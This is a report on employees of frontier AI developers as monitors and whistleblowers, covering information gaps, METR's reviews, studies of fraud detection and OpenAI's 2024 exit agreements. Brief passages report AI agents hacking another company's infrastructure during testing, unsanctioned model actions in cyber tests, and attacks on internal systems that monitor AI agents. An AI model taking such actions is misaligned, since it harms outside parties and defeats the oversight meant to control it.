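# Employees as monitors of frontier AI developers: what they know, what keeps them silent and what protects them

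## What employees of AI companies know that outsiders do not

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. American examples include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. These companies' current and former staff, contractors and board members, usually called insiders, know things about the models and the companies' conduct that regulators, journalists and the public do not. An insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company, is a whistleblower.

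Whistleblowers have exposed fraud and safety violations in many industries. Since 2024, legislators, researchers and some AI employees have also looked to them as a check on AI developers. The idea is appealing because governments still learn little about what goes on inside the companies, and employees already work there.

### The public, the company and the gap between them

Economists would call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) to act well on its behalf, as shareholders depend on managers. The problem arises from information asymmetry, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes as the agent having better or different information than the principal. The public is an unusual principal because it has no contract with the AI company. It still bears much of the risk if a model helps someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's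 computers, while the company decides which models to train and when to release them.

People inside an AI company know things about a model before release that outsiders do not, such as how readily it assists with an attack. They can also do or skip things out of outsiders' sight, such as cutting a week of tests. Economists call these problems hidden information and hidden action, or adverse selection and moral hazard. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies the same pair to the difficulty of overseeing AI systems themselves. A developer can therefore understand its own model poorly and still know far more about it than the public does.

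Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company would earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model a month early, and its engineers see a 1 per cent chance that an unfixed fault does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million. If courts would make the company pay a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss is $50 million, so releasing early is profitable. A regulator would tell the company to wait if it knew the engineers' estimate, but it doesn't.

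*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites an earlier case in which energy companies did not fully share their insights into climate change with policymakers or the public.

### What outsiders can see

Most of what the public learns about a developer's practices comes from the developer, either voluntarily or because a rule requires it. Bommasani and colleagues treat disclosure by employees as the exception. The main document is the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities, tests and known risks. On the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the California study uses, the major developers averaged 47 per cent for openness about risks and 31 per cent for openness about their efforts to reduce them.

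Those scores are two years old, and some companies now publish more. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that let outsiders know about "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and data generation and which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Outside testers also see some of what happens inside AI companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, has done more of this testing than most. METR's *Updates* lists pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as well as two three-week exercises in which testers attacked the internal systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR assess the risk of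 AI agents going rogue inside their companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Access of this kind comes with conditions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared internal data on how much AI speeds up its research, but kept the right to redact anything non-public. It then removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts.

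Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked for the full text. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December because the material could speed up rival developers, but accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne asked the same day for a confidential copy within a week (Byrne, 2026). At that point, some of Anthropic's employees knew more about the matter than the parliamentary committee did.

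Incidents are a third area where employees can know more than outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists several, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests. The public can learn of incidents like these from the institute without waiting for the developer to disclose them, but if something goes wrong on a developer's own machines and harms nobody outside, the public learns of it only if someone inside reports it.

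Finally, anyone can test a released model, but companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, as Bommasani and colleagues report, and a researcher who demonstrates a flaw risks a ban. Nobody outside the company can test a model before its release.

### What only staff see

Outsiders probably know least about unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they have released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios. Employees work with such models daily, while outsiders get at most a paragraph about them in a risk report.

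Employees also know how a model was tested. A system card gives the result that the company settled on, but the people who ran the tests know how earlier versions did, which tests they dropped and how many days they had. Bommasani and colleagues say the public needs to know how much time and access outside evaluators had before release, whether the developer paid them and whether it restricted what they may disclose. They find a similar gap in security. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the large file of numbers it consists of, has the model, yet outsiders cannot tell whether the leading developers use several basic protections, including access controls and the detection of insider threats. Staff can, and they may also know of breaches that the company never announced.

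METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives rare examples of this hidden material. To review one Anthropic risk report, METR received the company's internal review of that report, some results from internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, the questions from a staff survey, and five passages missing from the public text.

Non-public information can change how people read a public document. When METR wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it had a private version of Anthropic's next risk report and much other non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which a reader of the public report would have had trouble working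 out.

Staff also know who argued against a release and lost. A published report usually gives one conclusion, and the objections stay in meeting notes and chat logs.

### How information gets out, and who can check it

Many employees who report a concern start with a manager, a safety team or the board, and the public does not hear about it. The people who receive the report can check the claim better than outsiders because they can open the records, but they may also have made the decision the employee is questioning. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, looked at well-known whistleblowers from other fields. Half of them first reported to someone inside the organisation, but more than 80 per cent made their last report to someone outside it.

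A regulator with the power to demand documents can check a report without relying on the company's goodwill, but it may lack jurisdiction. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy. That may not be illegal, and if it isn't, an agency may have nothing to investigate.

A leak to a journalist reaches the public quickly, but the public cannot test it. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources and included replies from both companies. But readers don't learn who the sources are or how closely they worked with the models, so they have to trust the reporter's judgement.

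An employee who resigns publicly with a warning, as an Anthropic researcher did in a case that Fortune (2026) covered in September, attaches their name to it and gives up a salary. Outsiders can confirm that the person held the job, but the warning is harder to confirm because the person has often promised to keep the necessary details confidential.

An open letter can show that many employees share a view, but it gives little detail. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Anyone can look up the named signers and see where they work, but a letter like this contains a request and an opinion, and little that an outsider could verify. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list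 of signers saved on GitHub, includes 267 unnamed signers, almost a quarter of the total. That is a lot of caution for a letter that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed, though some of the 267 may work at other companies.

Outside reviewers can also learn what employees know by interviewing them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they had kept from upper management, but warn that employees may also censor themselves.

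### Contracts, shares and retaliation

Several ordinary features of a technology job affect whether an insider uses any of these routes. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract not to reveal confidential information, and companies with trade secrets have a legitimate reason to ask for one. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise the company, even with information that is already public. A former employee bound only by an NDA can still tell a newspaper that the company is reckless, but saying so would breach a non-disparagement agreement.

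Much of employees' pay comes as equity, meaning shares, options or units whose value follows the company's. Equity vests on a schedule, so the employee comes to own it in instalments and normally loses the unvested part on leaving. In a clawback, the company takes back or cancels equity the employee has already earned. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees often wait for a tender offer, an organised sale to approved buyers.

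Retaliation is when an employer dismisses, demotes or otherwise harms an employee for making a report. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. Contract terms and pay can also work together to discourage criticism. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' vested equity at risk unless they promised not to criticize the company.

### Employees as the public's monitors

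In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees are "among the few people who can hold [AI companies] accountable to the public". The stronger version of this idea, that employees are the public's best-informed monitors of AI developers, has support from other fields. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whistleblowing works particularly well where one side holds most of the information, as in corporate wrongdoing, although intellectual property protections often keep the most important information secret.

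Outside evaluators can know more than most employees about a particular question. By November 2026, METR probably knew more than most Anthropic employees about how much AI speeds up the company's research. But METR looked at only a few questions, for a limited time and with the company's consent, while employees are there every day and don't need an invitation.

Employees also know less than the word "insider" suggests. Developers publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for managing the gravest risks. Homewood and colleagues see an information gap between the people who carry out such a framework and nearly everyone else, including senior management, the board and employees with limited visibility. An engineer who trains models may know nothing about a failed biological-weapons test in the same building. Beri and Baker did find that at least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers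 they studied knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. But they drew their cases from lists of famous whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, and someone who knew only part of the problem is less likely to appear on such a list.

The company also hires and pays the people who would monitor it, which could bias their judgement. People who think the whole enterprise reckless probably mostly don't apply, and those who join stand to gain as the company's value rises. In a safety team the bias could run the other way, because some people take the job out of fear of the technology. Employment may also make people less candid. Of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter, eight had already left their companies. The four current OpenAI employees withheld their names, and the only current employee who gave one worked at Google DeepMind. Thirteen people is a tiny sample, but the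 pattern is what one would expect if salaries and shares discouraged some employees from speaking openly.

Employees who know the facts can still misjudge risk. Anthropic surveyed staff on their use of its models and cited the results in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the answers gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

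Staff also disagree. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills think that researchers can solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, and others say that the companies should stop training new ones. More documents would not necessarily settle the disagreement. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to put it together. An outsider who hears from one worried or calm employee learns how one person interprets the evidence. A report that a particular test failed on a particular date, or that managers cut the testing time from three weeks to one, is much more useful, because a colleague, a log file or an official with a subpoena can confirm or refute it.

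## How often employees expose wrongdoing in other industries

The AI industry is young and has had few whistleblowers, so it is hard to tell there whether employees make such reports often enough to rely on. Fraud offers better evidence because frauds that come to light leave lawsuits, news stories and investigators' files, which researchers have used to work out who noticed first.

### Frauds by large companies

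Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to find out who first exposed each big American corporate fraud from 1996 to 2004. They started with 2,171 class actions, lawsuits that shareholders bring as a group, and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, because companies often pay a small sum to end a weak claim. Further exclusions left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. These are alleged frauds, since the companies settled and almost never admitted anything.

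For each case, the researchers read around 800 news articles to identify who first brought the scandal to light. Sometimes this was not the person the press later called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became famous as the Enron whistleblower, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing the scandal.

The company itself revealed the fraud in 64 of the 216 cases, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Individual employees and outsiders exposed the other 152. Employees exposed 17 per cent of these, more than any other group. Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) exposed 14.5 per cent, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, and auditors 10.5 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator that polices this kind of fraud, exposed 7 per cent.

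So employees were the best single source, but someone else exposed the fraud first in five cases out of six. As a share of all 216 frauds, employees exposed about 12 per cent. Other employees probably knew, since Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing about them and often helping.

The 17 per cent may be too low, because the study credits the reporter if an employee secretly tipped them off and the article mentioned no source. This matters most for the biggest scandals. Giving more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24 per cent. Access to inside information made a person 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud before this weighting, but the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero after it. Journalists may investigate famous companies more thoroughly, or insiders at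 those companies may be contacting journalists. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Employees who exposed fraud tended to lose their jobs, while journalists who broke a fraud story tended to get better ones. Of the 27 employee whistleblowers, about ten hid their identity (the study gives 37 per cent in one place and 45 per cent in another). Among those whose names came out, 82 per cent said their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. The lawyer for James Bingham, a whistleblower at Xerox, expected him never to work in corporate America again.

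In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which strengthened employees' protection against dismissal for reporting fraud and made listed companies set up a confidential channel for complaints about accounting. Employees' share of exposures then fell from 18 to 13 per cent. Auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent after the same law and a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. These figures show no sign that protection works, but they are only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the period after the reforms was short and several changes came at once. Dyck and colleagues suggest that a law can protect someone's job without protecting their promotion prospects or friendships at work, and that it can't save a job at a company that goes bankrupt.

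The auditors' experience is also relevant to AI, because outside evaluators do some of the checking. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 per cent when someone else exposed the fraud. An evaluator such as METR, which needs a developer's permission for access, may feel similar pressure to be tactful.

### Frauds against the employer

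The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, runs a much larger survey every two years. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), investigators described the largest fraud each had handled between January 2024 and September 2025. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent 55 per cent of the tips, so their tips uncovered roughly 24 per cent of the frauds, and probably a little more, since some of the anonymous tips must also have come from staff.

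That is about double the 12 per cent in the earlier study. The two samples differ in many ways, but much of the gap probably arises because ACFE counts only frauds that people commit against the organisation they work for. An employee who reports a colleague for faking invoices is helping the employer. In the shareholder cases, the wrongdoers were usually running the company, so an employee who reported them was opposing management. An employee who objects to an AI developer's decision to release a model is in the same position.

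A perpetrator's rank seems to affect detection and punishment even when the employer is the victim. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months before detection, compared with 23 months for frauds by owners and executives. Companies fired 75 per cent of the ordinary employees they caught and 52 per cent of the owners and executives.

Tips also tend to come late. The frauds that tips uncovered had been running for a median of 12 months, compared with 6 months for those that surveillance or monitoring caught. The median was 11 months at organisations with a hotline or other formal way to report fraud and 17 months at those without one, although organisations that set up a hotline are probably more careful in other ways too.

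A tip that reaches the employer may go no further. Victim organisations in the ACFE survey kept 46 per cent of cases from law enforcement, and 35 per cent of those that did so cited fear of bad publicity. Since some companies hide even frauds committed against them, AI developers would probably not disclose every internal complaint about their own conduct.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Both of these studies start with frauds and identify who found them, whereas Beri and Baker start with whistleblowers. They took a random sample of 30 cases from two public lists, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, newspapers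 and academic work. Where the sources left a question open, they give a range, so "57 to 67 per cent" means 17 of the 30 cases clearly fit and 3 more might.

At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 per cent appeared to act partly for moral reasons. At least a third also seemed to hold a grudge, which an employer can use to discredit a report even if it is true. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, including unjust dismissal in 20 to 30 per cent of cases and death threats in at least 13 per cent. Only four people (13 per cent) sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it.

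Most of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. Many who began by reporting internally later reported it outside the organisation. Distrust may partly explain this, since in at least 40 per cent of cases the whistleblower had doubted that anybody would act on a report.

The Beri and Baker sample is biased towards famous, successful cases, which distorts some of these figures. It underrepresents anonymous whistleblowers, because it's hard to become famous without a name, so the 37 per cent in the corporate fraud study is probably closer to the truth. The sample probably also overstates the drift towards outsiders, because problems that a manager fixes after a private conversation don't get Wikipedia entries. The drift may still be real, as Beri and Baker cite another study, without the bias towards fame, that found the same pattern.

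The effect on the retaliation figure could go either way. A sacking makes a better story, which would raise it, but people whose employers silenced them before anyone listened are missing from the list, which would lower it. Compilers of such lists presumably prefer people they admire, which could exaggerate the share with moral motives. But Beri and Baker point out that an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found integrity, justice and altruism to be the main motives, even though those people stood to collect large rewards.

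The insider figure is the one most likely to mislead. If ten employees know about a dangerous defect and one reports it, the list gains one insider. If none of them reports it, the list doesn't change. A sample like this can therefore show that nearly all famous whistleblowers are insiders, but it can't show how many insiders become whistleblowers, which the public would need to know before relying on them.

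### Whether rewards bring more reports or worse ones

One way to get more insiders to speak is to pay them. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The government pays for much of the country's health care, so health-care employees have a realistic chance of a reward, while employees in most other industries don't. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the health-care frauds in their sample and 14 per cent of the frauds elsewhere.

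Health care might differ in other ways. People in heavily regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, or health-care companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more employees see what executives do. The researchers tested both explanations and the gap remained. I would still be cautious about the result, because the percentages imply that the sample had only about twenty health-care frauds and that employees exposed fewer than ten of them. A few cases either way would change the result a lot. The rewards were also very large. Three whistleblowers whose suits had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waits of five to ten years.

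A common worry is that paying for reports attracts bad ones. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of shareholder suits were frivolous against health-care companies than in other industries. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because an employee can make a worthless report that never leads to a shareholder suit.

Under a 2010 law, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when their tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million. The agency received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and about 27,000 in 2025. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the same two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips and about 12,000 of the 2025 tips. Everyone else sent roughly 11,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025.

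Payouts fell over the same two years. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records over $255 million for 47 people, and in 2025 the agency paid just over $60 million to 48. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that payouts then recovered to more than $158 million for 65 people in 2026. Money may still matter even though tips rose while payments fell, because the payments reward tips from earlier years and somebody deciding whether to report is thinking about their own possible award. But the number of tips doesn't prove that rewards work, since nobody knows how many the SEC would have received without them.

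A rewards programme needs staff to reject bad claims. In 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people and barred five from the programme over frivolous claims. Beri and Baker cite critics who say that the programme's 30 to 50 employees are far too few. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm so long as the agency doesn't act on them. If it often did, companies would expect a fine whether or not they obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey it.

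Experiments conflict on whether payment weakens the moral motives that seem so common among whistleblowers, according to a 2023 review by Wallmeier, but the same review finds that rewards make people more likely to report overall. That seems the best reading of the evidence. The health-care result supports it, and the SEC's totals add little.

### From fraud to AI risk

The finding that carries over best to AI developers is that employees learn about fraud in the course of their normal work, while a short seller or a regulator has to go looking for it. Dyck and colleagues mention the power company Northeast Utilities, where an employee could come across misconduct by management just by trying to maintain safety standards. An engineer who runs safety tests at an AI developer is in much the same position.

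The incentives carry over less well. Fraud is illegal, and a successful report usually ends in a fine that can pay for a reward. Releasing a model that the safety team thinks is too dangerous may break no law, in which case there would be no fine to share. Proposals to pay AI whistleblowers a share of penalties, including Beri and Baker's, would therefore depend on legislators first writing rules that developers can be penalised for breaking. Some misconduct at AI companies, such as lying to investors about a model's safety, might fall under the SEC's existing programme, but even there rewards are uncertain. In September 2025 the SEC recognised a whistleblower who had substantially advanced an investigation, but paid nothing because it had not collected any money. The money available for rewards can also shrink. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*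 (2026) that the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026 and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion.

Accusations of fraud are also easier to check, because there are invoices and bank records. Investors often judge them quickly. In the corporate fraud sample, share prices fell by an average of 20 per cent in the two days around the exposure. If an AI researcher says that a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there may be no document that settles the matter. The absence of a disaster wouldn't settle it either, since a disaster would be unlikely even if the researcher was right. An employee who knows this has less reason to expect that speaking up will achieve anything.

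Employees will probably expose a smaller fraction of the dangers at AI developers than of the frauds at other companies. They could still account for a larger share of the dangers that become public, because AI developers face much less outside scrutiny. Auditors with legal duties, short sellers and specialised regulators watch large listed companies, and in the corporate fraud study these groups found more than a third of the cases that companies hadn't revealed themselves.

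Timing may be the biggest difference. Most wrongdoing in the Beri and Baker sample was already under way, and it had typically lasted about three years in cases where the end date was known. A late report of fraud can still stop the losses and sometimes recover money, but a report about a dangerous model is most useful before the harm, when the evidence is weakest.

One of the thirty whistleblowers, David Lochridge, did face a problem of this kind. In 2018 he warned his employer, OceanGate, that its Titan submersible was unsafe. OceanGate fired him, and in 2023 the vessel imploded and killed the five people on board. His case is probably famous because the accident proved him right. If the company had listened and fixed the hull, few people would have heard of him, and a researcher sampling notable whistleblowers would not have found his case.

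## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity, 2024

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had for years asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and had told them they could lose their vested equity if they refused. Few outsiders had known, partly because the agreement forbade signatories from mentioning it. OpenAI dropped most of these terms within a week of the first news report. The case is unusually well documented because former employees leaked hundreds of pages of the paperwork.

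### From the resignations to the reversal

On 13 May OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a researcher on the same safety team, resigned that week, and the team was then dissolved. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

On 17 May, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox, offered a reason why people who left OpenAI said so little about it. She had seen the exit agreement, which barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement or broke it could lose all their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars.

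OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Vox published a second story, with leaked documents bearing several executives' signatures. Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting that day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and was releasing most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

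### What the papers required

OpenAI paid staff partly in units, which are stakes in its for-profit company. Departing employees received a separation letter that gave them 60 days to sign a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue over past events, or lose any vested units. Employers often ask for a release in return for severance pay, which the employee would not otherwise get. OpenAI offered nothing in return except the units people had already earned.

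*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the release's main clauses. Besides promising not to sue, the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. Defamation law covers only false statements, but a true statement can be derogatory, so a former employee who accurately said that managers had rushed a safety test might have breached the contract.

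Another clause required the employee to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". A third made anyone who broke these promises liable for all damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit.

OpenAI's separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed the offer expired after seven. One employee asked for another week to read the documents, and a company representative refused. When a second employee asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

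Most people signed. One who instead hired a lawyer received new paperwork, in which OpenAI dropped the threat to take away his units but said he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still have owned the units, but might never have been able to sell them.

The incorporation documents of the holding company that managed employees' equity gave OpenAI the authority for all this. They repeated the 60-day rule and let OpenAI, at its own discretion, reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero and choose who could sell in a tender offer. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) describes another provision, which let the company buy out a former employee at any time for "fair market value". That alarmed people who had reported a fair market value of $0 to the tax authorities when they received their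 units. A unit's value can change after the grant, but former employees who asked OpenAI whether they could lose their units for nothing had reason to want a clear answer. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or forced a sale at $0.

### What the executives had signed

Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice-president in charge of personnel, signed the separation letter with the 60-day rule. Lightcap signed the agreement with the lifelong ban on criticism. Altman signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and his were the only signatures on the page.

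One of the two claims Altman made in his defence was that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity. No former employee has come forward with an example of it doing so. But the claim did not rule out barring someone from every tender offer, since that would not take back their equity. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC in June that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. However, in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

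Altman's claim that he hadn't known about the provision is harder to assess. Chief executives often sign long documents drafted by lawyers without reading them closely, so his signature doesn't prove he knew about the clause, though it did make him formally responsible for it. Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon's account is hard to reconcile with emails from that spring, in which employees who handled departures were still citing the equity rule as settled policy. This suggests that at least some people at the company knew what the documents said.

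In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the practices and the extent of his involvement (Fortune, 2025). Markov, who by then worked for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, filed the declaration in support of a brief by twelve former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. His account has some weight because he was at OpenAI, but the signed documents are stronger evidence, and they do not establish Altman's state of mind.

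### What OpenAI gave up, and when

The message of 23 May applied to people whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It released former employees from the clauses they had signed "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. A plausible reason to keep these agreements in force is that the employee may have wanted the company's promise and given up something for it.

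The exception may still have mattered. An employee normally needs some bargaining power to get a mutual clause, so the people who remained bound were probably more senior than average. OpenAI didn't publish a list of them, but one guess at the time was that they were mainly the group who had left to found Anthropic.

The release was also less uniform than it looked. Some former employees received an email saying that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. Others were released only from the clauses on criticism and on soliciting staff or clients, and the clause that kept the agreement secret apparently stayed in force. One person, who left when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit and so had no equity to lose, wanted to announce the release but realised that this would reveal the agreement's existence. This person wrote to the personnel department for permission and got it,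 but others may not have asked.

The LessWrong post estimated from a list of former staff that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. The 500 is an upper guess, and several people on the original list wrote in to say that they had never signed. The post asked other former employees who were free to speak to say so. The idea came from warrant canaries, which are statements on companies' websites that they have received no secret government demand for data. If a company removes the statement, readers can guess that a demand has arrived. Similarly, as more former employees announced that they were free, the silence of the rest would become more noticeable.

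OpenAI kept its power over tender offers for another month. In late June it told shareholders that current and former employees would have the same sales limit, that it would stop excluding people who had joined competitors, and that it would not enforce the forced buyout, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). OpenAI said it had excluded competitors' employees because the law required it to give every seller in an offer the same information, which had included confidential details of its dealings with Microsoft. That is a reasonable worry about a competitor's staff, but it doesn't explain why someone who had left to teach or retire had a lower limit.

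If holders wanted to sell more shares than investors wanted to buy, OpenAI would still cut back former employees' sales first. The company also did not say whether former employees could join its donation rounds, in which staff gave vested equity to charity and received a tax benefit. The change formally covered former employees who worked for competitors. When OpenAI held a tender offer that December, Fortune (2024) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two colleagues might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned.

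### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and did not sign the exit agreement. He had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle highly advanced AI responsibly, and he wanted to be able to say so. The New York Times reported in June that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million. He had written that it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

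Under the terms in his exit papers, he was giving up all his vested equity. In May, OpenAI promised that even people who had refused to sign could keep their units, which let him keep his. He couldn't have known that when he refused. He later signed the open letter of June 2024 that asked AI companies to let employees raise concerns.

Kokotajlo's choice shows how much money employees stood to lose by speaking more than it shows that a determined employee could always speak. He was unusually worried about the technology and prepared to lose most of his savings, and a system of public warning that depends on such people will produce very few warnings. Three others, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, said that they were not subject to the agreement, either because they had refused it or because OpenAI had never offered it to them.

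### Why an unused threat can work

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never cancelled anybody's equity. In a hypothetical case, a former employee with $2 million in vested units thinks that publishing a critical article carries a 5 per cent chance of losing them. The expected cost of publishing is $100,000, and the personal benefit is almost nothing. Many people would decide against it, and if everyone did, the company would never have a reason to cancel any equity. The lack of cancellations therefore doesn't show whether the threat was an oversight that nobody meant to use or a deterrent that worked perfectly.

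The secrecy clause made the threat harder to judge. Former employees might have learned from one another that the company never acted on it, but the agreement forbade them from discussing its terms. The clause also misled outsiders, who would naturally assume that someone who left a safety team and said nothing had seen nothing badly wrong. Before May 2024, they could not tell whether a contract was the reason for the silence.

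Beth Barnes, who signed the agreement when she left OpenAI and went on to lead research at METR, wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She said she had assumed the clause did not cover factual criticism, and that it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity. Lawyers later told her that the agreement was probably unenforceable. Signing it still had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps her word and can be trusted with confidential information.

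Barnes thought other things did more to silence researchers. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already ruled out criticism based on what someone had seen inside the company. AI companies could also punish critics informally, by being less keen to collaborate with them or making life harder for their friends who still worked there. And many researchers preferred to be seen as neutral experts.

If she is right, removing the non-disparagement clause freed people to criticise OpenAI using public information, but insiders are most useful for what only they know, and that was still confidential. But Barnes sold her equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest, and she is describing her own motives in hindsight. Someone with a mortgage and all their savings in OpenAI units may have worried more about the same clause. The former employee who told CNBC that he needed further assurances before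 he could "feel safe from retaliation" evidently did.

### What research on secrecy contracts has found

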